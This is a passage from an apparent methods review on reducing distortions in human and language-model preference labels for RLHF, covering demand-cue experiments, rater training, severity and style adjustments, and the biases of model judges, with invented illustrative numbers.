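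Blinding also cannot prevent a company from choosing which results to publish. Singh and colleagues found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, and that the site let some companies publish only their best scores. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, even if voters are unbiased and don't know which model they are rating. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with Meta and has entered its own models on the site. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score, including those from private tests.

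### Asking people to predict the expected answer

The result a developer hopes for is harder to hide, because annotators can try to work it out. Asking them afterwards may not reveal whether they did. Corneille and Lush describe a 1969 dispute about experiments in which people came to like nonsense syllables after seeing them paired with pleasant words. Page gave participants a 17-item questionnaire and found the effect only among those who had noticed the pairings and worked out the experiment's purpose. Staats, who had helped devise the original experiment, replied that such a thorough questionnaire put participants under strong pressure to claim they had worked out the purpose.

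Orne's alternative was the quasi-control, in which researchers give people the same information as participants but ask them to imagine the experiment or act a part in it. In a 1967 study by Bem, observers who received the instructions and materials from attitude-change experiments could predict how the real participants had responded. In hypnosis research, people who only pretended to be hypnotized behaved so much like hypnotized people that experimenters could not tell them apart.

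A developer could use the first kind to check annotation guidelines. Suppose 200 people look at pairs of responses, one warm and one blunt, and predict which one the company expects its annotators to choose, rather than giving their own preference. Half read the full guidelines with worked examples, and half read only "Choose the better response". If 75% of predictions favor the warm response with the full guidelines and 55% without them, people are inferring from the guidelines that the company wants warmth. The second group is necessary because people may assume that a company wants whatever they like themselves.

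This result would not show that annotators act on the suggestion. Orne warned that quasi-controls can never prove that demand characteristics caused a finding, only that the experiment has not ruled them out. The method can also miss cues, because someone who reads the guidelines for ten minutes doesn't know what an annotator learns from months of rejected work.

The comparison is most useful for testing a change to the guidelines. If annotators choose warm responses more often under a new version, and people who only read the two versions predict the same increase, the new wording may have changed what annotators think the company wants rather than how well they judge. The developer could then rewrite the passage and collect new predictions before paying for more labels.

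### Giving groups opposite cues

The second design measures how far annotators' answers move when they know what the developer supposedly wants. It gives two groups opposite cues, as de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth did when they told some people that they expected high answers and others that they expected low ones. In their model, a person's natural answer, a0, shifts by w × b / c, where w is the wish to please, b is the belief about what the researcher wants and c is the reluctance to change the answer. If the cues push b to -1 and +1, the groups answer a0 - w/c and a0 + w/c. The natural answer must lie between these two, even though nobody observes it directly. An answer given without either cue can differ from a0 by at most half the gap between the two groups' answers.

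To apply this to preference labeling, a developer could prepare 500 pairs of responses, each with a warm and a blunt version of the same facts. The developer randomly assigns 450 annotators to three groups of 150, and each annotator judges ten pairs, so every pair gets three judgments in each group. All the instructions are identical except for one sentence, modeled on those that Woodley and colleagues used:

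- The warm-cue group reads that the developer expects people with these instructions to choose the warmer response more often than they normally would.
- The blunt-cue group reads the same sentence about the blunter response.
- The third group reads no such sentence.

Afterwards, everyone says which kind of response they think the developer expected people to choose. The main comparison is the share of warm choices in the warm-cue group minus the share in the blunt-cue group. The group without a cue shows where ordinary labeling falls between them. These results are invented:

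| Warm choices with blunt cue | No cue | Warm cue | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 58% | 59% | The cues barely matter, and annotators prefer warmth |
| 54% | 60% | 68% | Annotators prefer warmth, but the size of the preference is uncertain |
| 42% | 58% | 66% | A demand effect could account for the whole preference |
| 50% | 65% | 66% | Annotators may already think the developer wants warmth |
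| 63% | 58% | 53% | Annotators resist the cues, so the usual bounds do not apply |

In the second row, the score gap in favor of warmth is between 0.16 and 0.75 on the Bradley-Terry scale, so the developer can be fairly sure which style annotators prefer, but not how strongly. In the third row, the range is -0.32 to 0.66, so even the preferred style is unknown. The answers about the developer's expectations help explain the results. If the two cues did not change those answers, a small gap in choices means only that people missed or disbelieved the cue. In the fourth row, the answers would show whether annotators without a cue already thought the developer wanted warm responses.

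Each group makes 1,500 choices, but one person's ten choices tend to be alike. If they correlate at 0.05, the 1,500 choices give about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. Each share then has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and the gap between the cued groups has a margin of about 4. The two-point gap in the first row is therefore consistent with no effect or with an effect of about six points. Using 50 annotators per group with 30 pairs each would give the same number of choices but widen the margin on the gap to nearly 6 points. Three judgments are too few to draw conclusions about a single pair, but the developer could compare large categories, such as medical and creative requests.

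The bounds hold only if the artificial cues are at least as strong as the real ones. A stated expectation usually affects people's answers less than a request for a favor, and both may be weaker than an annotator's fear of losing next month's work. Telling annotators that future work depends on complying would be a stronger cue, but it would put them under real pressure. The experiment also covers only the feature named in its cues, so narrow bounds for warmth would not rule out a demand effect on length.

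### What a developer cannot hide

Annotators who are meant to apply the developer's standard need guidelines. A company that wants concise answers, for example, has to tell them so. But the guidelines don't have to reveal which of two models the company hopes will win, or that a new version is supposed to be warmer. The worked examples can also be written by someone who doesn't know which model is new, so that the examples aren't designed to favor that model's style.

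Consent also limits what a company can hide from annotators. People may reasonably want to know that their answers will train an AI, and the company may have a duty to tell them, but knowing this can change their choices. Telling every annotator the same thing prevents differences between groups but does not recover the answers they would have given without knowing. The company can still withhold the result it hopes for, because annotators do not need to know it to decide whether to take the job.

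Experiments with false labels or false expectations go further than hiding cues, because they mislead people. Zhu and colleagues argued that swapped labels posed minimal risk and that the study would not have worked if workers had known the true authors. Wu misled participants about which response they had chosen, then explained the deception in writing at the end and let them withdraw their data. A developer who runs the warm-and-blunt experiment could do the same, but would have to keep the annotators' choices out of training until they had decided whether to withdraw them, because removing the influence of those choices from a trained model is much harder than deleting them from a dataset.

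## Training raters and correcting their scores

Hiding cues doesn't change annotators' own standards and habits. A developer can try to change these by training annotators before the work starts, or estimate their effects afterwards and correct the scores.

### Four kinds of rater training

Most of the evidence on training comes from performance appraisal, in which people score employees' work. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, compare four kinds:

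- Rater error training warns people about leniency, halo and other common errors.
- Performance dimension training explains the qualities that raters will score and how the scale works.
- Behavioral observation training teaches people to notice and record what happened.
- Frame-of-reference training teaches a shared standard, usually one that experts have set.

*Teaching raters to see*, an article on assessment in health education, lists the steps of frame-of-reference training. Raters compare examples of better and worse performance, score practice cases, get feedback on their scores and discuss their reasoning. An AI developer could do the same with chatbot answers. Annotators might read three answers about a drug interaction that pharmacists had scored 2, 4 and 6, then score ten more and learn where and why their scores differed from the pharmacists'.

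Rater error training can make scores less accurate. Suppose a rater correctly gives three good answers a 5, a 6 and a 6. After a lesson on leniency, the rater worries about giving too many high scores and changes them to 3, 5 and 6. The scores now look less lenient but are less accurate. *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamovlis, 1990) cites earlier research in which this training gave raters "biased response sets", or new scoring habits. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues report that the training reduces the errors it targets but may lower accuracy.

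### What training does to accuracy

In this research, accuracy usually means closeness to experts' scores. A 1994 meta-analysis by Woehr and Huffcutt found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations on average. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) included more than four times as many studies and estimated the improvement at 0.50. With an improvement of that size, the average trained rater is more accurate than 69% of untrained raters, if accuracy follows a bell curve. Differential accuracy, which measures whether a rater's scores rise and fall with the experts' scores, was among the measures that improved most. This is encouraging for preference data, which depend more on the order of responses than on the level of the scores.

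Not every study finds that training helps. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of surgical assessments*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training and had them rate trainees' suturing and knot-tying. Training had no significant effect on reliability or validity, but the results leaned toward a benefit, and a trial of this size could easily miss a moderate one.

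Rosales Sánchez and colleagues tested rater training on 85 students and 42 employees, who rated videos of an office worker. Those who took a course combining all four kinds of training came closest to the experts' scores for how well the worker did the assigned tasks. But the student groups had only 15 to 19 people each, and students joined whichever group fit their schedules, so the groups may have differed from the start.

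*Rater training*, a study that separated the parts of frame-of-reference training, found that practice made raters more accurate and that feedback on their practice ratings increased the improvement. The instruction raised agreement between raters but did not make them more accurate than the control group. Written standards alone can also be insufficient, as a list of reference examples was for at least some raters in *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of search dog handlers.

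### Higher agreement, lower validity

Training can raise agreement among annotators while making their judgments less accurate. Suppose annotators independently pick the more helpful of two answers 75% of the time. A trainer then teaches them to prefer the answer with more citations. They follow this rule 95% of the time, but that answer is more helpful in only 70% of pairs.

| | Before training | After training |
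|---|---|---|
| Two annotators agree | 62.5% | 90.5% |
| One annotator is right | 75% | 68% |
| The majority of three is right | 84% | 70% |

The majority vote suffers most. Before training, annotators made different mistakes, which a vote could partly correct. Afterwards they mostly make the same ones.

A developer can detect this problem only by comparing annotators' ratings with a standard that did not come from the training. Experts can supply that standard if annotators are meant to apply company policy, but not if they are meant to represent the public.

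AI projects already use such training. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), seven annotators scored AI responses on 20 attributes, attended a workshop to resolve their disagreements, and then scored again. The researchers compared both rounds with the answers of three experts. If the second round repeats the same items, people can improve by remembering what the workshop decided, so new items are needed to test whether they learned a standard.

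Training doesn't always produce usable data. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, linguistics annotators trained for a semester with homework and group discussion. Their agreement was still too low for the researchers to consider the labels reliable enough to train a classifier.

After training, developers often mix test items with known answers into the annotators' work. These items can catch an annotator who has stopped reading, but they are poor at detecting small differences in skill. An annotator who is right 80% of the time will score between about 64% and 96% on most sets of 25 test items. If the items include close calls, they can also select for annotators who share the developer's taste, as qualification tests can.

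### Making choices fit the algorithm

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's choices fit the formula that a learning algorithm assumes. Participants learned a game in which a delivery vehicle crosses a grid, with points for different objects and terrain, and then compared pairs of short paths. The researchers knew what each path was worth because they had taught everyone the scoring rules.

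They considered two main ways of comparing paths. Under partial return, a person prefers the path that collects more points. Under regret, a person prefers the path whose decisions lose fewer points relative to the best possible play. Suppose each move loses 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. The vehicle starts five moves from the goal and makes three. Path A picks up a coin but ends six moves from the goal, while path B ends two moves from it.

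| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Points collected on the path | -3 + 1 = -2 | -3 |
| Best possible final total | -2 - 6 + 50 = 42 | -3 - 2 + 50 = 45 |
| Points given up | 3 | 0 |

Both rules use the same S-shaped formula as the Bradley-Terry model. Partial return predicts that people choose A 73% of the time, because A collected one more point, while regret predicts that they choose B 95% of the time. An algorithm that assumes partial return when people choose by regret will learn the wrong values for coins and moves.

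The researchers tried three interventions. They showed some participants each path's partial return (the points collected) or its regret (the points given up). They trained others to calculate and use one of these numbers, with practice and feedback. For a third set of participants, they changed only the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", while others read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage the use of partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage the use of regret.

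| Intervention | People per group | Moved choices toward partial return | Moved choices toward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No significant change |

Showing raters the numbers worked for both rules, but it is only a proof of concept because the numbers come from the true reward function, which developers are trying to learn by collecting preferences.

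Training is more practical, but it carried over only partly to a new game about a spaceship with different scoring. People trained in partial return kept using it, while people trained in regret followed it no more closely than the control group did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning another game tired these participants, who reported more trouble focusing. The control group's choices already fitted regret fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

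Rewording a question can have unintended effects. In a version of the game where tunnels moved the vehicle to a random place, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the vehicle ended up. The question moved choices significantly toward regret instead of the rule the researchers intended.

These results are less certain than the table suggests. The training and rewording experiments had nine or ten people per group, and the significance tests appear to treat each person's choices as independent. Trained participants also saw a reworded question, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training from the effect of rewording. The interventions usually led to better play by algorithms trained on the choices, but the researchers judged this from graphs, without a statistical test. In the original game, training people in partial return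 made the algorithm's results worse.

None of the tasks involved language-model responses. RLHF for chatbots usually treats a response as a single decision, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that this largely removes the difference between the rules. That difference could matter more for AI agents that work through many steps. If an agent deletes a file without checking and it happens to be the right one, a rater may answer "Which run had the better outcome?" and "Which run shows better decisions?" differently. Getting people to follow either rule would improve validity only if the developer had chosen the right question.

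### Adjusting scores with shared responses

Training rarely removes all differences between raters, so developers may also need to correct the scores. Correcting them requires some responses that more than one rater has scored. In this invented example, model X wrote responses 1 and 2, model Y wrote responses 5 and 6, and another model wrote the two shared responses.

| Response | Rater A | Rater B | Rater B, adjusted |
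|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (model X) | 6 | | |
| 2 (model X) | 4 | | |
| 3 (shared) | 5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 4 (shared) | 6 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 5 (model Y) | | 5 | 6.5 |
| 6 (model Y) | | 3 | 4.5 |

Suppose rater A gives model X's responses an average score of 5, and rater B gives model Y's an average of 4. Y's responses could be worse, or B could be stricter. Both raters also score a shared set of responses, on which A averages 5.5 and B averages 4, so B appears to be 1.5 points stricter. Adding 1.5 to B's scores raises Y's average to 5.5, half a point above X's.

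Two shared responses are far too few for a real decision. B scored one of them one point lower than A did, and the other two points lower. If the true difference is one point, X and Y tie. The adjustment also puts B's scores on A's scale, though A's standard may not be the right one.

The many-facet Rasch model makes the same kind of adjustment for many raters at once. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five raters per response, with enough overlap to connect all the raters. Many of the summaries they analyzed had scores from only one rater, but most raters scored all 19 systems' summaries of each article they read, which provided links. T5, a model that had not learned from human feedback, had the highest average score of the systems. After adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above it and above the human-written summaries. Severe raters, including the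 one who kept to the middle of the scale, had scored one of these two models.

That reversal needs confirmation. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately for each system because they could not estimate a joint version. Separate analyses do not necessarily share a zero point, so comparing systems across analyses is less secure than comparing them within one.

Zhang and Esposito had a stronger basis for adjusting scores of the AI interviewer because their two main reviewers overlapped in nine batches. They warn that if a reviewer is strict only about delays, adding the same amount to every score could lead the company to fix the wrong fault.

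They checked the result against evidence from outside the ratings. Over the same period, support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. Users' willingness to complain might have changed, but the direction of the change was consistent with the adjusted scores.

Severity adjustments suit graded scores. For yes-or-no labels, analysts often use a model by Dawid and Skene, which estimates how often each rater catches true cases and how often each correctly rejects false ones. Suppose half of all responses are unsafe. One careful rater flags 90% of unsafe responses and 20% of safe ones, while two weaker raters flag 60% and 40%. If the careful rater flags a response and the others don't, the odds that it is unsafe are

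(0.9/0.2) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 2

The model therefore gives a 67% chance that the response is unsafe, although most raters called it safe. The model leaves out differences between items, so Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, add terms for how difficult an item is, how well it separates the categories and how easy it is to guess. But when there are no known answers, such models infer each rater's accuracy from the pattern of agreement, so if most raters share a mistake, a rater who avoids it looks inaccurate.

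### Controlling for length and formatting

A related method estimates how much of a model's success comes from style. For each comparison between an answer by model X and one by model Y, an analyst fits

log odds that X wins = (strength of X - strength of Y) + b × (length of X's answer - length of Y's answer)

Further terms can account for lists, bold text or emoji. Arena's style adjustment, which lowered the rank of Meta's experimental Llama 4 model, uses terms like these.

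Suppose X wins about 60% of its comparisons with Y, a gap of 0.41 in log odds, and its answers are typically 100 words longer. If each extra 100 words adds 0.3 to the log odds, the gap at equal length is 0.11, and X would win 53% of the time. The analyst estimates the length effect, b, from comparisons in which the difference in length varies. For example, X might win 53% of the time when the answers are equally long and 67% when its answer is 200 words longer. If X's answers were always exactly 100 words longer, the analyst could not separate length from strength. Severity and quality are inseparable for a similar reason when raters share no responses.

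The regression shows that longer answers win more often, but not why. Suppose 0.2 of the 0.3 comes from useful detail, such as how to treat a second fabric, and 0.1 comes from annotators being impressed by length. The correct gap would then be 0.31, which gives X a 58% chance of winning. Full style control reduces the gap to 0.11, removing credit for the useful detail. It could also favor a model whose answers are short because they omit safety warnings.

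To separate the two, a developer needs an experiment that changes length without changing the useful content, for example by padding some answers. The developer might then be able to subtract only the 0.1. Even that correction may be unnecessary if the developer only wants to learn which answers users enjoy.

### Repeated items and inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking preference data by repeating some items in a later session, repeating others in different words, randomizing the order of presentation, and asking several questions about each construct. They suggest excluding or giving less weight to answers from people with no opinion, and improving the question when people construct their preferences on the spot. In their view, one measure of noise per annotator is not enough, because these problems need different treatment.

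Giving careless raters less weight wastes less data than removing them. In the earlier example, the careless rater had a multiplier of 0.3 on the gap between two responses, compared with 1 for the careful rater. When two responses are close in quality, the information in a choice is proportional to the square of the multiplier. The careless rater's choice therefore provides 0.09 times as much information as the careful rater's, so it takes about 11 of them to match one careful choice.

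To identify careless raters, a developer should repeat pairs with a clear winner:

| Gap between the responses | Careful rater repeats the same choice | Careless rater repeats the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 51% |
| 3 | 91% | 59% |

The two raters are hard to tell apart on the close pair, because even the careful one often changes their answer. These figures depend on people not remembering their first answer.

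Checking consistency also fails to catch annotators who rely on a shortcut, such as always picking the longer answer, because they repeat their choice every time. An annotator with a real but weak preference, who picks A 75% of the time, repeats the same choice only 62.5% of the time. A rule that kept only annotators who repeat at least 80% of their choices would therefore remove this annotator and keep those using the shortcut.

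Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging the most extreme 5% of raters on measures such as severity, and using the results to give targeted feedback. A percentage rule will flag people in any large group, even if everyone performs well, so flagged raters should get a closer look before being removed.

Ghafouri and colleagues do not establish whether filtering or weighting improves reward models. Testing this would require training reward models on the full dataset, the corrected dataset, and a dataset with randomly chosen raters removed, then comparing the models on judgments that were not used to decide which raters to filter.

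### Model judges are raters too

Some developers replace annotators with language models, which can agree with careful human raters more closely than crowd workers do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared the two on texts from 14 papers, 20 texts from each. Krippendorff's alpha with human coders averaged 0.329 for language models and 0.199 for crowd workers. Both figures are low, and the higher one could partly reflect errors the models share with the coders. In the study of evaluative language, a language model was consistently more accurate than the trained linguists, but the researchers did not consider its labels reliable enough to train a classifier either.

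Two studies from August 2026 applied methods for studying human raters to model judges. Sunkavalli had 12 models score 977 Portuguese essays from 0 to 1000. Compared with human scores, the most lenient model averaged 30 points too high and the strictest 189 points too low. Yet the models' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who chose a judge by correlation alone would miss these differences in severity.

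On a set of English essays, the average scores of two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while the averages of 11 models covered 15% to 33% of it. A range across 11 models will naturally be wider than the gap between two people, but Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations and found that the models varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human pair.

Asking the same model several times does little about this. Sunkavalli's published variances imply that one model's score for an essay typically differs from the average of all possible judges by about 98 points. Averaging ten calls to the same model reduces this difference only to 89, because the model's severity and its deviations on particular essays remain. Averaging ten different models reduces it to about 31. But different models can share an error, and the average of all 12 models was still about 88 points below the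 human scores.

Model judges also shifted in severity between versions in all five comparisons of an older model with a newer one. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, so a school that switched judges between terms could have mistaken the change for a sharp decline in students' writing. Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts reliably. Detecting the smallest shift, of 19 points, required about 100 essays.

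Human scores can correct part of the models' severity. Without correction, the models' typical error against the human scores was 191 points. Correcting for each model's average offset, estimated from ten human-scored essays, reduced the error to 167 points, and using 100 essays reduced it to 160. This correction does not fix errors specific to individual essays. With a pass mark of 600, one strict model wrongly failed 56% of all essays before correction. Afterwards it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. The human scores came from practice websites that did not document their raters, so they are only a reference point.

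The models also showed halo. Scoring each quality in a separate request roughly halved it overall and reduced it in five of the six models tested. Sunkavalli found no credible sign that models showed more halo than trained human raters did on the same English essays.

Sachdeva and Boudol studied nine language models rating social media comments on ten questions about hate speech. All nine were more likely than the median person to report hateful features. They were especially likely to apply the general label "hate speech", but less likely than expected to report dehumanization, violence or calls for genocide. A single adjustment for severity would therefore have been wrong for many of the questions.

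Sachdeva and Boudol also reversed the order of the questions, which made four of the nine models significantly less likely to give the more hateful answer. For the most affected model, the odds of giving it fell by 46%. These four scored lowest of the nine on a general index of capability, so stronger models may be less sensitive to order, though nine models are too few to establish a pattern.

The study also shows that models can agree on ratings even when the measurement is unsound. They agreed well about whether comments called for violence (alpha 0.758), although the five answer options did not work as an ordered scale.

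Other results are more favorable. In *Judging the Judges*, a language model scoring English essays matched a human expert's overall severity. When severity differs, a simple instruction can help. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 too often gave positive verdicts on suggested design improvements. Adding one sentence that encouraged conservative judgments raised its kappa with the majority of human votes from 0.40 to 0.48, compared with an average of 0.724 between expert annotators.

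As with human raters, severity cancels out when a model judge compares two answers directly, but a bias toward longer answers does not. In Sunkavalli's test, correcting for severity also did not demonstrably change which judges ranked best. The larger difference from human raters is that a model judge's bias affects every label it produces, rather than one annotator's share of the data. Developers still need some human scores to detect this bias, and errors in those scores will carry over into the correction.

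### Remedies and their evidence

| Distortion | Remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Demand characteristics | Hide the hoped-for result and measure the effect of opposite cues | Economists have used opposite cues to bound the effect, but not in preference labeling |
| Different standards | Frame-of-reference training with practice and feedback | Average gain in accuracy of 0.50 standard deviations in Roch and colleagues; no significant effect in Maniar's trial |
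| Answering a different question from the one intended | Reword the question or train people to answer it | Mixed results from small groups comparing paths in a game, in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues |
| Severity | Have one rater judge both responses, or adjust scores using shared responses | Cancels by arithmetic in direct choices; adjustment revealed a hidden improvement in Zhang and Esposito |
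| Drift | Rescore a fixed set of responses | Detected most version changes in model judges in Sunkavalli; little evidence for people |
| Halo effect | Collect each score separately | Halved halo in model judges; separate questions on one form may not be enough for people |
| Liking for length or formatting | Style control, or experiments that keep the content the same | Changes rankings, but regression alone can also remove real quality |
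| Position on the screen | Randomize the order | Nearly cancels by arithmetic when each response appears equally often in each place |
| Inconsistency and non-attitudes | Allow "no preference", repeat items, and weight or remove raters | Changes some harm labels in Ghafouri and colleagues; benefit to reward models unknown |
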